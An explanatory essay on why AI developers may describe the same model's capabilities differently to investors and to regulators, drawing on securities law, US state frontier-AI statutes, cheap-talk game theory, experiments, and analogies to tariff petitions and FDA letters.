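# How AI developers describe their models' capabilities to investors and to regulators

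## What AI developers gain and risk when they describe their models

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train large AI models and sell access to them. They describe what those models can do in pitches to investors, in advertising, in filings and testimony to governments, and in the *system card*, the report on test results, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. An *investor-facing claim* is a statement about capability made where the speaker gains by looking impressive, such as in an earnings call, a funding pitch or a product launch. A *regulator-facing claim* is made to an official body, or in a document that determines which safety duties apply, and there the speaker often gains by looking modest. A company that wants both investment and light safety duties therefore has reasons to describe the same model in two ways.

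A developer can give investors and regulators different impressions of the same model without lying. Suppose a company called Larch (invented, like its numbers) tests a new model on 50 computer-security tasks. With custom tools and twenty attempts at each task, the model solves 38 of them, or 76%. With ordinary tools and a single attempt, it solves 11, or 22%. Larch's safety policy sets a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which extra safeguards apply, at half the tasks. In its funding pitch, Larch writes that the model can solve three quarters of a set of expert security problems. In its safety report, it writes that the model solved 22% under standard conditions and stayed below the threshold. Both statements are true because they describe tests with different levels of *elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Larch reported the strong-elicitation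 result to investors and the weak-elicitation result to regulators.

### What each audience rewards

*When AI Puffery Becomes Actionable Securities Fraud* (Polek, 2026) cites work on annual reports by Basnet, Elias and colleagues (2025), which found that when companies first disclosed something substantive about AI, their share prices rose by more than the market's general movement would explain. Polek interprets this as investors rewarding credible signals rather than the mere mention of AI. The direction of the effect is unsurprising, but the finding concerns listed companies, so it bears only indirectly on a laboratory raising billions from private funds.

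Customers also pay for capability, but they can try the product and cancel their subscription if the model can't do the job. Investors are often paying for models that don't exist yet, so they have nothing to try. Recruits presumably prefer to work where the strongest models are, and a researcher choosing between offers can see little of either company's unreleased work. This point about recruits is an inference, since nobody seems to have measured how capability claims affect hiring, as finance researchers have done for share prices.

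Developers can avoid extra duties by describing their models modestly to regulators. A model that crosses a threshold in the company's safety policy may need more expensive safeguards or a later release, and alarming claims can lead to new legislation. In court, a company is usually better off if it has said nothing precise. An investor who sues over a boast must identify a specific statement and prove it false, and a person who sues over an injury can use an old boast to argue that the company knew how powerful its product was.

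Publicising a lead may help a developer win customers and staff from competitors, but those competitors also learn what is possible and how fast they have to move. A developer can therefore have purely commercial reasons to keep a strong result quiet, so silence about a capability isn't by itself evidence that the company is hiding it from officials.

### The law against overstating

The main American rule against inflated claims is Rule 10b-5, which both private investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, can enforce. It forbids untrue statements of *material* fact in connection with buying or selling securities, as well as omissions of material fact that make the rest misleading. A fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor's decision. Whoever sues must also show *scienter*, meaning roughly that the speaker knew the statement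 was false or was reckless about it. The rule also covers private start-ups that sell shares to venture funds.

Many boasts about AI are not legally material because judges treat them as *puffery*, praise too vague to count as a factual promise. Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025) recounts how a federal court in Ohio excused the lending company Upstart for calling its model a "fairly magical thing", but not for claiming a "significant advantage" over traditional models based on FICO credit scores. A lender can check the second claim against loan data, but not the first.

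Hedging also helps developers defend against investor suits. Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, attribute the dismissal of a suit against the software company GitLab partly to its steady use of phrases such as "we believe" and "we think". The investors had three former employees who alleged gaps in performance, but none identified a particular feature that fell short. The outcome of such suits depends a good deal on how exact the company's original words were, as a ruling on the driverless-taxi company Cruise also showed. Bongiorno, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *2 AI Washing Rulings Apply Familiar Securities Fraud Rules*, find the same pattern in early 2026, with suits going forward only where plaintiffs can point to internal facts from the time that contradict specific, verifiable statements about present conditions.

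Federal law protects companies' forecasts more than their descriptions of what their products do now. Under *§ 78u–5* of the U.S. Code, private plaintiffs cannot recover for a *forward-looking statement*, such as a revenue projection or a plan for a future product, if the company labelled it as one and attached meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without those warnings, plaintiffs must prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. A claim that a model will do a scientist's work in two years is therefore much safer to make than a claim that it does so today.

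The statute has gaps that matter to AI developers. It protects only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, it excludes statements connected with an initial public offering, and it limits private suits but not the SEC's. A company it doesn't cover can rely on "bespeaks caution", a doctrine developed by judges that also protects forecasts with adequate warnings. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) notes that private companies can use it too.

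*AI washing* means overstating how much a product or company uses AI, or what its AI can do. The SEC brought its first cases under that label in March 2024, against two investment advisers. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) traces the cases from these two to Kubient, an advertising company whose former chief executive went to prison for a year and a day, and then to Nate.

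Nate was a New York start-up whose founder said its shopping app used AI to complete purchases on any retail site. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC also sued him. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), a prospective investor asked Saniger in February 2020 how often a human had to step in. He replied that, looking at "the automation piece only" and assuming a representative user base, "success ranges from 93% to 97%". The SEC alleges that people, including contract workers overseas, were then completing virtually every order by hand. In June 2021, the month Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million, an employee confirmed to Saniger in a chat message that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

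The Justice Department's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* gives the automation rate as "effectively zero percent". Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to the internal dashboard that showed the rate and told people the data was a trade secret. The SEC alleges that engineers stood by during product demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through, and that Saniger gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors whose orders they were to complete promptly. The SEC puts the money raised at over $42 million, and prosecutors put it at more than $40 million. Saniger pleaded not guilty, and the allegations remain unproven. In June 2026, Quinn Emanuel described the case as the first over AI disclosures to head for trial rather than settle.

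Nate is legally an easy case because people inside the company had a figure that was close to the opposite of the one investors heard. Larch's investors would have no such evidence, because the model really did solve 76% of the tasks. Their best argument would be that the pitch misled them by leaving out the twenty attempts per task, which they would call a material fact. None of the AI cases on Quinn Emanuel's list involves a developer of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the SEC has yet to show how it would treat a subtler claim like Larch's.

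Private suits are more common. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026), a midyear count, records 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, after 15 in 2024 and seven in 2023. Investors filed another 15 in the first half of 2026. Those 15 suits were 13% of the period's filings, excluding merger cases, but accounted for $385 billion, or 73%, of the fall in market value that Cornerstone measures when the alleged deception ends.

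Cornerstone warns that the loss measure indicates neither liability nor damages. Fewer than half of the 2026 suits concerned the development of AI; others were about data centres and hardware. Weiner (2026), in *Inflated AI claims are under fire*, cites data from the consultancy Secretariat showing that a significant majority of 51 AI-related suits over five years alleged overstatement. But lawyers look for gaps between what a company said and its results after its share price drops, so the number of suits partly reflects investors' disappointment.

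### The law against understating

Investors seldom sue because a product turned out stronger than its maker said. The pressure not to understate a model's capabilities comes mostly from newer safety laws, the first of which in the United States was California's Senate Bill 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, reached its final form on March 27, 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

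California's SB 53 covers *frontier developers*, companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. An analysis by the California Assembly shows that those with revenue under $500 million face lighter reporting duties. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York's final text adopts California's definition of a covered model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York now also defines large developers by revenue. Neither test depends on what a model can do, so a developer cannot avoid these laws by calling its model weak. A developer benefits from modest claims later, when it rates its model against the thresholds in its own safety policy.

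Both states make every frontier developer publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, and a system card can serve as that report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists what New York requires in the report: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions on use. The list does not include test scores. Large developers must also publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of death or damage on a very large scale. ZwillGen, a law firm, says that under SB 53 developers may redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

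Some information goes only to officials. In California, large developers send summaries of their risk assessments for models used internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) reports that New York will require confidential summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when someone faces imminent death or serious injury.

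Both laws also ban materially false or misleading statements. California's ban covers developers' statements about catastrophic risk from their models and how they manage it, as well as large developers' statements about compliance with their own frameworks. The California Assembly's analysis records two late changes that softened the ban: lawmakers exempted good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, and they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

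The bigger legal risk may be indirect. Pao, Brien and Quinn, who advise companies at the law firm Cooley, argue that every transparency report and incident report creates a record that a court can compare with what the company told investors. They imagine a company whose transparency report describes incident reporting for one family of models, while its chief executive tells investors that the reporting covers every system customers build on them. They also point to a new Connecticut law that requires large developers to give their directors quarterly summaries of anonymous internal reports about catastrophic risk. A plaintiff could use those summaries to argue that the company knew its public account was wrong.

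The change matters more than the size of the fines suggests, because a safety statute that caps fines at $1 million can supply the evidence for a securities suit over billions in lost market value. The confidential filings are a weaker check, since investors can compare them with a developer's pitch only if litigation, an investigation or a leak reveals them.

### What both sets of rules leave free

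Larch could probably keep both of its sentences. Its safety report would be open to challenge if an internal message showed that staff chose the single-attempt test to stay under the threshold, because Larch would then struggle to claim good faith. Without such a message, Larch could say that most people will use the model with one attempt and ordinary tools, and that its framework describes exactly that test. California holds developers to frameworks they write themselves, so a company that promises only weak elicitation can easily comply.

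Developers have just as much freedom over when they disclose. The public reports are due when a developer deploys a model, so a company can use a powerful system internally for months without publishing anything about it beyond its general framework. The forward-looking-statement law doesn't require developers to update an outdated forecast. The reporting rules also don't stop a developer from announcing a striking result the week before a funding round, or from saving an awkward one for the system card. Developers can choose what to emphasize, too. Larch would have disclosed both figures even if it printed the 76% in an appendix to its safety report and the 22% in the summary.

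The law encourages developers to describe their models vaguely, which is bad for outsiders. Plaintiffs can disprove a precise claim, so lawyers tell their clients to be less precise. Pao, Brien and Quinn recommend plain, nontechnical language in public statements as safer, and Pao, Waxman and Piroli, in the earlier article on the 2025 cases, called a drift toward vaguer descriptions "unfortunate but foreseeable". The same pressure may affect safety statements. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason to avoid the subject. The good-faith exemption weakens that argument, but a cautious legal department might still prefer to say nothing.

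The incentives discussed so far lead developers to play up their models' capabilities to investors and play them down to regulators, but the two don't always conflict. A model that can break into a well-defended network is dangerous, and the same ability makes it very valuable to anyone who sells network defence. An investor who reads a frightening safety report may conclude that the company is ahead of its competitors, so a developer that publicises danger isn't necessarily acting against its own interest.

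Some developers may also gain from regulation itself. Fixed compliance costs are a larger burden for a small company than for a large one, so a market leader might welcome rules that its challengers can't afford, and might play up the dangers of AI to get them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are poorly suited to that purpose, since both put their heaviest duties on the companies with the most revenue. A licensing system, or a ban on releasing models above some level of ability, could favour incumbents much more.

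## When a claim heard by two audiences can be believed

Developers gain by overstating a model's capabilities to investors and understating them to regulators. An audience that knows this should discount what it hears, so it doesn't have much reason to believe a developer that speaks to it alone. Both audiences may have more reason to believe a developer that has to tell them the same thing. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) worked out the conditions under which they do in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*.

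Their game-theoretic model covers *cheap talk*, meaning claims that cost nothing to make, bind no one and can't be checked at the time. A developer's own assessment of an unreleased AI model comes close to that. Test scores are slightly stronger evidence, but outsiders usually can't rerun the tests.

### The model, step by step

Suppose Larch, the invented developer with the two test results, has a new model that is either strong (state 1) or modest (state 2). Larch knows which, but investors and the regulator know only the odds. Larch makes a claim, and then investors decide whether to fund the model and the regulator decides whether to impose strict duties. Investors want to fund the model only if it is strong. The regulator wants strict duties for a strong model and light ones for a modest one. Larch's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each decision.

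Let v1 be how much more Larch gets in state 1 when investors learn the truth than when they believe the opposite, and let v2 be the same difference in state 2. Let w1 and w2 be Larch's corresponding gains when the regulator learns the truth. A negative value means Larch does better when that audience believes the opposite.

If Larch talks to investors alone, truthful talk is stable only if v1 and v2 are both at least zero. The condition must hold in both states because investors learn nothing from the word "strong", even when it's true, if Larch would also say it about a modest model. The same condition applies to w1 and w2 if Larch talks to the regulator alone. When both audiences hear the same claim, Larch can't persuade investors without also persuading the regulator, so only the totals matter, and v1 + w1 and v2 + w2 must both be at least zero.

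Where these conditions fail, the listeners ignore what Larch says and act on the odds they started with, because they know its incentives. Economists call this *pooling*, because the strong and the modest developer sound alike. Pooling is always possible, even where truth-telling is too, because Larch's claims can't affect listeners who have decided to ignore them.

In the first of three examples, v = (5, −2) for investors and w = (−3, 4) for the regulator. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real company. A strong Larch gains 5 if investors know it is strong, and a modest Larch loses 2 if they know it is modest. A strong Larch loses 3 if the regulator knows it is strong, and a modest one gains 4 if the regulator believes it is modest. In private, Larch would always tell investors "strong" and the regulator "modest". In public, a strong Larch that tells the truth gets 5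 − 3 = 2, and a modest one gets −2 + 4 = 2. Lying gets zero in either case, so Larch tells the truth.

If regulation is weak, with w = (−0.5, 0.5), and nothing changes for the investors, the totals become 4.5 and −1.5. A modest Larch then does better by claiming strength, because the strict duties that follow cost it less than the funding brings in, so "strong" is uninformative. If regulation is very costly, with w = (−8, 9), the totals are −3 and 7. The strong Larch now lies instead and claims to be modest, because it would rather lose the investors than face the regulator, so "modest" is uninformative.

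Regulation therefore has to matter to the developer, but not too much. Suppose that being thought strong by the regulator lowers Larch's payoff by the same amount whether or not it is strong. That amount must be between 2 and 5 for the public claim to be honest, because being thought strong by investors raises Larch's payoff by 5 if it is strong and only 2 if it isn't. If the gain from investors were 5 in both cases, the loss from regulation would have to be exactly 5.

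Honesty requires both that the two audiences create opposite incentives and that being thought strong is worth more, on balance, to a developer whose AI model is strong than to one whose model is weak. The second condition seems to be the weakest point in applying the two-audience model to AI. It is plausible if a weak company that raises money on an exaggerated claim soon disappoints its backers and can't raise more, but less so if the money lets the company train a better model before anyone notices.

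The signs can also change. A market leader that hopes for a licensing system might want the regulator to think its model is dangerous. With w = (3, −4), the totals become 8 and −6. Both audiences now reward the claim of strength, so a modest developer would make it too, and making it in public doesn't make it more credible. A frightening announcement is good evidence only if the regulator's reaction would harm the developer.

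### Five possible outcomes

Farrell and Gibbons distinguish five outcomes, based on whether truthful talk is stable in private and in public. The table gives an example of each.

| Outcome | Investors (v) | Regulator (w) | Total | Honest in private with | Honest in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | (5, 3) | (1, 1) | (6, 4) | both | yes |
| One-sided discipline | (5, 3) | (−3, 4) | (2, 7) | investors only | yes |
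| Subversion | (5, 3) | (−8, 9) | (−3, 12) | investors only | no |
| Mutual discipline | (5, −2) | (−3, 4) | (2, 2) | neither | yes |
| No communication | (5, −2) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (4.5, −1.5) | neither | no |

In *mutual discipline*, a speaker who would mislead either audience alone tells the truth when both hear the same message. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that wants a high bond rating and low wage demands. Privately, it would tell the rating agency that business is good and the union that business is bad, and it may be honest only when both are listening.

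The cases with v = (5, 3) need an investor with whom Larch benefits from being honest, such as a backer who will hold it to delivery dates that a modest model would miss. In *one-sided discipline*, Larch's incentive to be honest with this backer is strong enough to keep its public claims honest, and the regulator benefits. In *subversion*, Larch's fear of the regulator is stronger, so it stops being honest in public, and the backer loses information it could have had in a private meeting. Farrell and Gibbons compare this to letters of recommendation, whose writers may be less frank if the subject will read them.

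Subversion is a real argument against making developers say everything in public. But it can't happen with both audiences at once, because if Larch would be honest with each audience in private, it will be honest with both together.

### Two documents, or one document read two ways

Larch reports 76% in its funding pitch and 22% in its safety report, which are separate messages. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, describe a public message as a commitment not to tell each listener a different lie. They prove that a speaker who can send private messages deals with each listener as if the other weren't there. If investors read only the pitch and officials read only the report, the private conditions apply to Larch, and with v = (5, −2) and w = (−3, 4) it fails both. It doesn't matter that both percentages are true, because Larch would have given investors an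 impressive number and officials a modest one whichever kind of model it had built, as long as it could find a flattering test and an unflattering one.

Publishing both the investor pitch and the safety report isn't enough to make a company's claims believable. Officials also have to read the pitch, and investors have to read and understand the safety report. Even when both audiences read the same sentence, they can interpret it differently. Suppose Larch publishes the claim that its model solves most expert security problems "with suitable support". Investors focus on the problems it solves, while the regulator notices that ordinary users have no such support and becomes less concerned. Each audience can help keep the company honest with the other only if both draw the same conclusion from the claim. A prospectus, the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public, comes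 closer than most documents to meeting this condition because both audiences have reason to read it closely.

Larch may also prefer to say nothing. Suppose everyone thinks the model has a 40% chance of being strong, investors will fund it if that chance is above one in three, and the regulator imposes strict duties only if it is above one in two. If Larch stays silent, it gets the funding and the light duties. In the mutual-discipline example, silence is worth 5 to a strong Larch and 4 to a modest one, while telling the truth is worth 2. Farrell and Gibbons expect a speaker in this position to refuse to speak in public but still make meaningless statements in private. A developer can therefore have good reason not to make a public claim even when that claim would be most useful to outsiders.

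The advice reverses if investors would refuse to fund without further news and the regulator would already impose strict duties. A strong Larch then loses 3 by staying silent and a modest one loses 2, so both would rather speak. The model thus predicts that developers will be vague when investors are eager and regulators are relaxed, since those conditions already roughly suit them.

Capability comes in degrees, which Goltsman and Pavlov's model can represent by letting the truth fall anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Each listener has a *bias*, the gap between the action that listener would choose and the one the speaker wants. Under the simplest version of their assumptions, a speaker addressing both listeners publicly behaves as if facing one listener whose bias is the average of the two. If investors would act 0.5 lower than Larch wants and the regulator 0.5 higher,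 the biases cancel and a public statement can reveal the exact truth, even though neither audience could learn anything from a private one.

If investors agreed with Larch completely and the regulator was still half a point away, the average gap would be a quarter of a point, which is enough to stop all public communication. If the regulator were somewhat closer, Larch could credibly send two distinct messages, such as "low" and "high", but nothing finer. In practice, public claims might often be honest but coarse in this way.

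Goltsman and Pavlov also find that a speaker who combines public and private messages can often convey more than with either alone. This is mildly encouraging for California's mix of public reports and confidential summaries, but the result depends on how the two kinds of message fit together, and nobody designed California's rules with this model in mind.

### When the message is an action

Companies also communicate through actions that cost them money. Farrell and Gibbons mention a puzzle from the inflationary 1970s, when many firms were slow to drop an accounting method that probably raised their taxes. The method also showed higher profits, and firms like the stock market to think their profits are high. The reported profit reaches two audiences, but it isn't cheap talk, because the tax bill depends on the figure itself, whatever the tax office believes. A developer's rating of its own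 model against a capability threshold is similar if the company's safety policy ties safeguards to the rating. A high rating then costs the company money even if no official reads it.

Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, study a firm whose choice of financing is seen by both investors and a competitor. The firm knows something that they don't, and the competitor's response affects the firm's profits. In their model, all the reasonable equilibria are often pooling, meaning that firms with different private information choose the same financing, so neither investors nor the competitor can tell them apart.

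*Capital Structure with Countervailing Incentives* (Spiegel and Spulber, 1997) models a problem closer to the AI developer's. A firm wants investors to think it is valuable and its regulator to think its costs are high, so that the regulator lets it raise prices. When the firm's investment is large, high-cost and low-cost firms choose the same mix of debt and equity. When the investment is small or medium-sized, high-cost firms may issue more equity and low-cost firms may borrow more.

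This analogy is loose because no regulator sets the price of AI models. It still counts against a hopeful reading of Farrell and Gibbons in which two audiences with opposed interests keep a company's claims truthful. Those opposed interests can also lead every company to make the same safe choice, and then an outsider can't learn much from how a developer raises money.

### The model in the laboratory

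In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) tested the theory on 48 Princeton students. In each round a computer tossed a coin and showed the result only to the sender, who then reported "heads" or "tails", truthfully or not. Receivers saw the report and chose between two actions. Players could see from the payoff tables where their interests clashed. Students first played 18 rounds in pairs and then 20 rounds in groups of three, in which one sender gave the same report to two receivers. The five three-person games matched the five outcomes in the table above. The computer reshuffled groups and roles every round so that nobody could build a reputation.

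The mutual-discipline game had the same structure as Larch's first example. With one receiver, the sender gained 20 points from being believed about heads and lost 10 from being believed about tails. With the other receiver, these payoffs were reversed. A sender speaking to both therefore gained 10 points (40 cents) by telling the truth in either case. In the two versions where senders spoke privately to one receiver, they told the truth 43% and 63% of the time, while an uninformative report would be right 50% of the time. When they spoke publicly to both, they told the truth 94% of the time, and the two receivers acted on the report 95% and 92% of the time.

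Subversion also occurred, but less strongly than theory predicted. Senders who had been truthful 97% of the time with a friendly receiver alone were truthful 80% of the time when a hostile receiver was also listening, compared with a predicted 50%. In all ten of Battaglini and Makarov's comparisons between a private game and its public version, the theory correctly predicted whether the senders' behaviour would change.

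Receivers did worse, and their mistakes seem more relevant to investors and regulators than the senders' successes. In the private halves of the mutual-discipline game, receivers acted on the report 81% and 85% of the time, although it was little more reliable than a guess. Their interests conflicted with the sender's in only one of the two states, which may have made the conflict harder to notice. An investor or regulator who hears a developer privately could easily make the same mistake by reasoning that the company has nothing to hide if the model really is good.

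In the one-sided-discipline game, hostile receivers were too suspicious. Senders were truthful 92% of the time because they gained more from being honest with the friendly receiver than from deceiving the hostile one. Yet hostile receivers acted on the report only 17% of the time, compared with 56% when the sender communicated with them privately. Battaglini and Makarov think these receivers focused on their own conflict with the sender and overlooked the other receiver. A regulator who dismisses everything a developer says to investors as marketing would make the same error.

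Students in the three-person games made fewer mistakes with practice, and improved fastest in the games that had confused them most. But they had advantages that real audiences lack. They could see the sender's payoffs on a screen and learned after every round whether the report had been true. An investor has to guess what a developer stands to lose from its regulator. Companies petitioning for tariffs offer a less controlled test with real money at stake, because they have to tell officials they have been injured while reassuring shareholders.

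A second experiment also found more honesty than theory predicts, but with less benefit. In *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, Li and Peeters had senders play an established firm with a motive to understate the size of its market to two possible entrants. The messages still carried truthful information and receivers picked it up, yet their entry decisions were no more efficient than they could have been without communication. The entrants' choices affected each other. Farrell and Gibbons leave out this complication, which would apply to rival labs reading each other's announcements.

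### What the model omits

Farrell and Gibbons set reputation aside in a footnote. AI developers release models every few months and raise money repeatedly, so a company might tell investors an unwelcome truth today so that they trust the company next year. Reputation could then support honest talk in private, where Farrell and Gibbons's theory predicts none. Reputation works best for claims that someone eventually tests, such as a launch promise about a released product. A claim about a model that stays inside the company may never be tested.

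The model also has no penalty for lying. If one is added and v2 = −2, a modest Larch would stop boasting to investors in private once the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) reached 2. Smaller penalties may do harm. *Regulating Product Communication*, a theoretical paper on fines for false claims about product quality, concludes that low fines are always worse than no fines, and that high fines help only if truthful disclosure is fairly cheap. The paper studies competition between sellers of ordinary products, so its result may not apply directly to California's $1 million cap, but it is a reason not to assume that a small fine is better than none.

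In the theoretical model, the developer is also a single mind that knows whether its AI system is strong. In a real company, the finance staff may write the pitch while the safety team writes the risk report, and each may believe what it writes, so the two audiences can get different messages without anyone planning to deceive them. Disagreement within the company can also help outsiders, because an employee who thinks the public account is wrong can tell an official or a journalist, and a claim meant for one audience then reaches the other. Sometimes nobody at the company knows what the system can do, because nobody has yet tried hard enough to find out.

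## Companies seeking tariffs and drug approvals

Manufacturers that ask their government for protection from imports face nearly the same conflict as AI developers. They gain by looking unprofitable to trade officials, but their shareholders and lenders want to see profits. Accounting researchers have measured how much this conflict distorts reported profits.

Drug makers are a looser comparison because they have no reason to look weak to their regulator. The drug studies therefore address only half of the AI problem, which is what companies tell investors while the official record is secret. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) turns down a drug, it explains why in a letter to the company, and until 2025 the company usually decided how much of that letter to tell investors about.

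### How managers can lower a reported profit

*Dumping* means selling goods abroad for less than their normal value, usually the price at home. World Trade Organization rules let a country put an extra tariff on dumped goods if they have injured its own producers. In the United States, the Commerce Department decides whether goods were dumped, and the International Trade Commission (ITC) decides whether the dumping injured domestic producers. *The Market Valuation of Managed Earnings in a Regulatory Setting* (Godsell, 2015) reports that Commerce almost always finds dumping, while the ITC finds injury in about half of cases. The outcome therefore depends largely on the injury decision, and part of the evidence for injury is the profit that the petitioning companies themselves report.

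A company's profit differs from the cash it takes in because accountants record income when the company earns it and costs when they arise, regardless of when the money moves. *Accruals* are the difference between profit and operating cash flow. Some follow almost mechanically from the business, such as the yearly depreciation of a factory. Others depend on managers' judgement, such as how many unpaid bills to write off or how much value old stock has lost. *Discretionary accruals* are the part of reported profit that comes from this judgement. For example, a manager who expects fewer customers to pay their bills reports a lower profit, without necessarily breaking any rule.

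Outsiders can't observe discretionary accruals directly. Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, estimated them by predicting what each firm's accruals should have been and treating the rest as discretionary. The prediction has this form:

expected accruals / assets = a × (1 / assets) + b × (change in revenue / assets) + c × (fixed assets / assets)

"Assets" means the firm's total assets at the start of the year, and dividing by it puts large and small firms on the same scale. Revenue matters because growing sales usually leave more customers owing money, and fixed assets matter because factories depreciate. Jones fitted a, b and c separately for each firm, using data from that firm's earlier years.

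Suppose a steelmaker with $500 million in assets takes in $40 million in cash and reports a profit of $25 million. Its accruals are −$15 million. If the accruals predicted from its history are −$10 million, the remaining −$5 million, or −1% of assets, counts as discretionary.

Jones applied the method to a few American firms under ITC investigation. In the year the ITC finished investigating, their discretionary accruals reduced profits by more than the model predicted, as one would expect if managers were trying to make their firms look injured by imports.

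On its own, Jones's result would be fairly weak evidence, mainly because companies ask for protection when business is bad. A slump also causes honest write-offs, and models of this type are unreliable for firms with extreme results. Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh point out in *The effects of firm growth* that such models can also falsely detect manipulation if they don't account for growth.

### The European cases

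*Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe* (Godsell, Welker and Zhang, 2017) also found that European Union firms that started antidumping investigations made accounting choices that lowered their reported profits around the start of a case. The paper describes the effect as both economically and statistically significant.

Welker gave preliminary figures in the QSB Insight interview *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*. European officials typically compare a company's profits in the years of alleged dumping with its profits in the couple of years before. After allowing for cash flow and sales, the researchers found that the unexplained part of earnings raised reported profits by about 1% of assets in the earlier years and lowered them by about 1% in the years of alleged dumping. A company that really earned 6% on its assets throughout would thus appear to have fallen from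 7% to 5%.

The best evidence that firms did this deliberately comes from how the EU sets its tariffs. Officials calculate a dumping margin, which measures how far the foreign firm has undercut normal prices, and an injury margin, which is the tariff needed to undo the harm to local producers. They then impose the smaller of the two. The petitioners' accounts affect the injury margin, and Welker thinks firms can often predict which margin will apply. The preliminary results showed the distortion concentrated in cases where the injury margin set the tariff, and the published study also reports more distortion where accounting data directly affect the size of the tariff. A slump can't easily explain this pattern, because there is no obvious reason for firms to have had their worst years in the cases where the injury margin was the smaller figure.

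Other differences between firms are also consistent with deliberate distortion. The distortion was smaller when more firms joined a petition and when the petitioners were further apart. Godsell and colleagues suggest that the firms were free-riding, since every local producer benefits from a tariff and each would rather let others distort their accounts to get it.

Firms that issued shares or borrowed during a case lowered their reported profits less, as expected under the two-audience model. Welker told QSB Insight that the distortion was also more pronounced in private firms than in public ones, which have analysts following them and a share price to protect. This finding is also preliminary, and public and private firms differ in many other ways, including how closely outsiders examine their accounts.

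Firms that distort their accounts less are not necessarily more honest. Welker explains that public firms have their own reasons to overstate profits, so their accounts may be closer to the truth partly because this incentive at least partly offsets the incentive to understate profits in a trade case. Firms that can raise money during a trade case may also be healthier than those that can't, and so have less bad news to exaggerate.

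The incentive reverses after five years, when governments review whether to keep a tariff. Companies then want to show that protection is helping, and Welker reported that they managed profits upward. Godsell cites the same finding for American reviews. The finding may not be conclusive, because a tariff that works would produce a real recovery, which can distort an accruals model's estimates as a slump can.

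### Who noticed

ITC staff told Jones in interviews that they didn't adjust the financial data that petitioners gave them. According to Godsell's summary, Jones argues that officials are under little pressure to scrutinise the data because the consumers who pay for a tariff each lose too little to organise and complain. The preliminary American results suggest that the tactic worked, because firms that lowered their reported profits more were more likely to win a finding of injury.

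Investors did better, but only after a company's first petition. Godsell compared how closely share prices followed reported earnings in 187 firm-years involving American trade cases and in about 213,000 other firm-years. Investors gave a company's earnings the usual weight when it first petitioned and less weight when it petitioned again, mainly if it had an above-average following among institutions, short sellers and analysts. At five-year reviews, investors discounted the earnings of petitioning firms generally.

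Investors' initial mistake of believing understated profits probably helps keep companies honest, because a low figure hurts a company's share price only if shareholders believe it. Once they learn to ignore it, the company can understate its profits to officials with little effect on its share price. If AI investors learned to treat modest safety ratings as legal boilerplate, they would be better informed, but developers would lose the same restraint and regulators could be worse off.

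### What drug makers tell investors about a rejection

The FDA sends a *complete response letter* when it has reviewed an application and can't approve the drug in its present form. The letter describes the problems and often what the company could do about them. Lurie, Chahal, Sigelman and colleagues, who had access to these letters as FDA researchers, studied 61 sent between August 2008 and June 2013 for *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015). They divided each letter and any matching press release into separate statements, then checked which of the agency's statements the company had passed on.

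Companies issued no press release for 11 of the 61 letters, which The BMJ's *The many problems of the research enterprise* (2015) compares to leaving a clinical trial unpublished. Another 13 press releases contained nothing that matched the letter. In total, the press releases covered 93 of the FDA's 687 statements (14%), according to *FDA researchers make case for more transparency*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. They covered 30 of 191 statements about whether the drug worked and 22 of 150 about whether it was safe.

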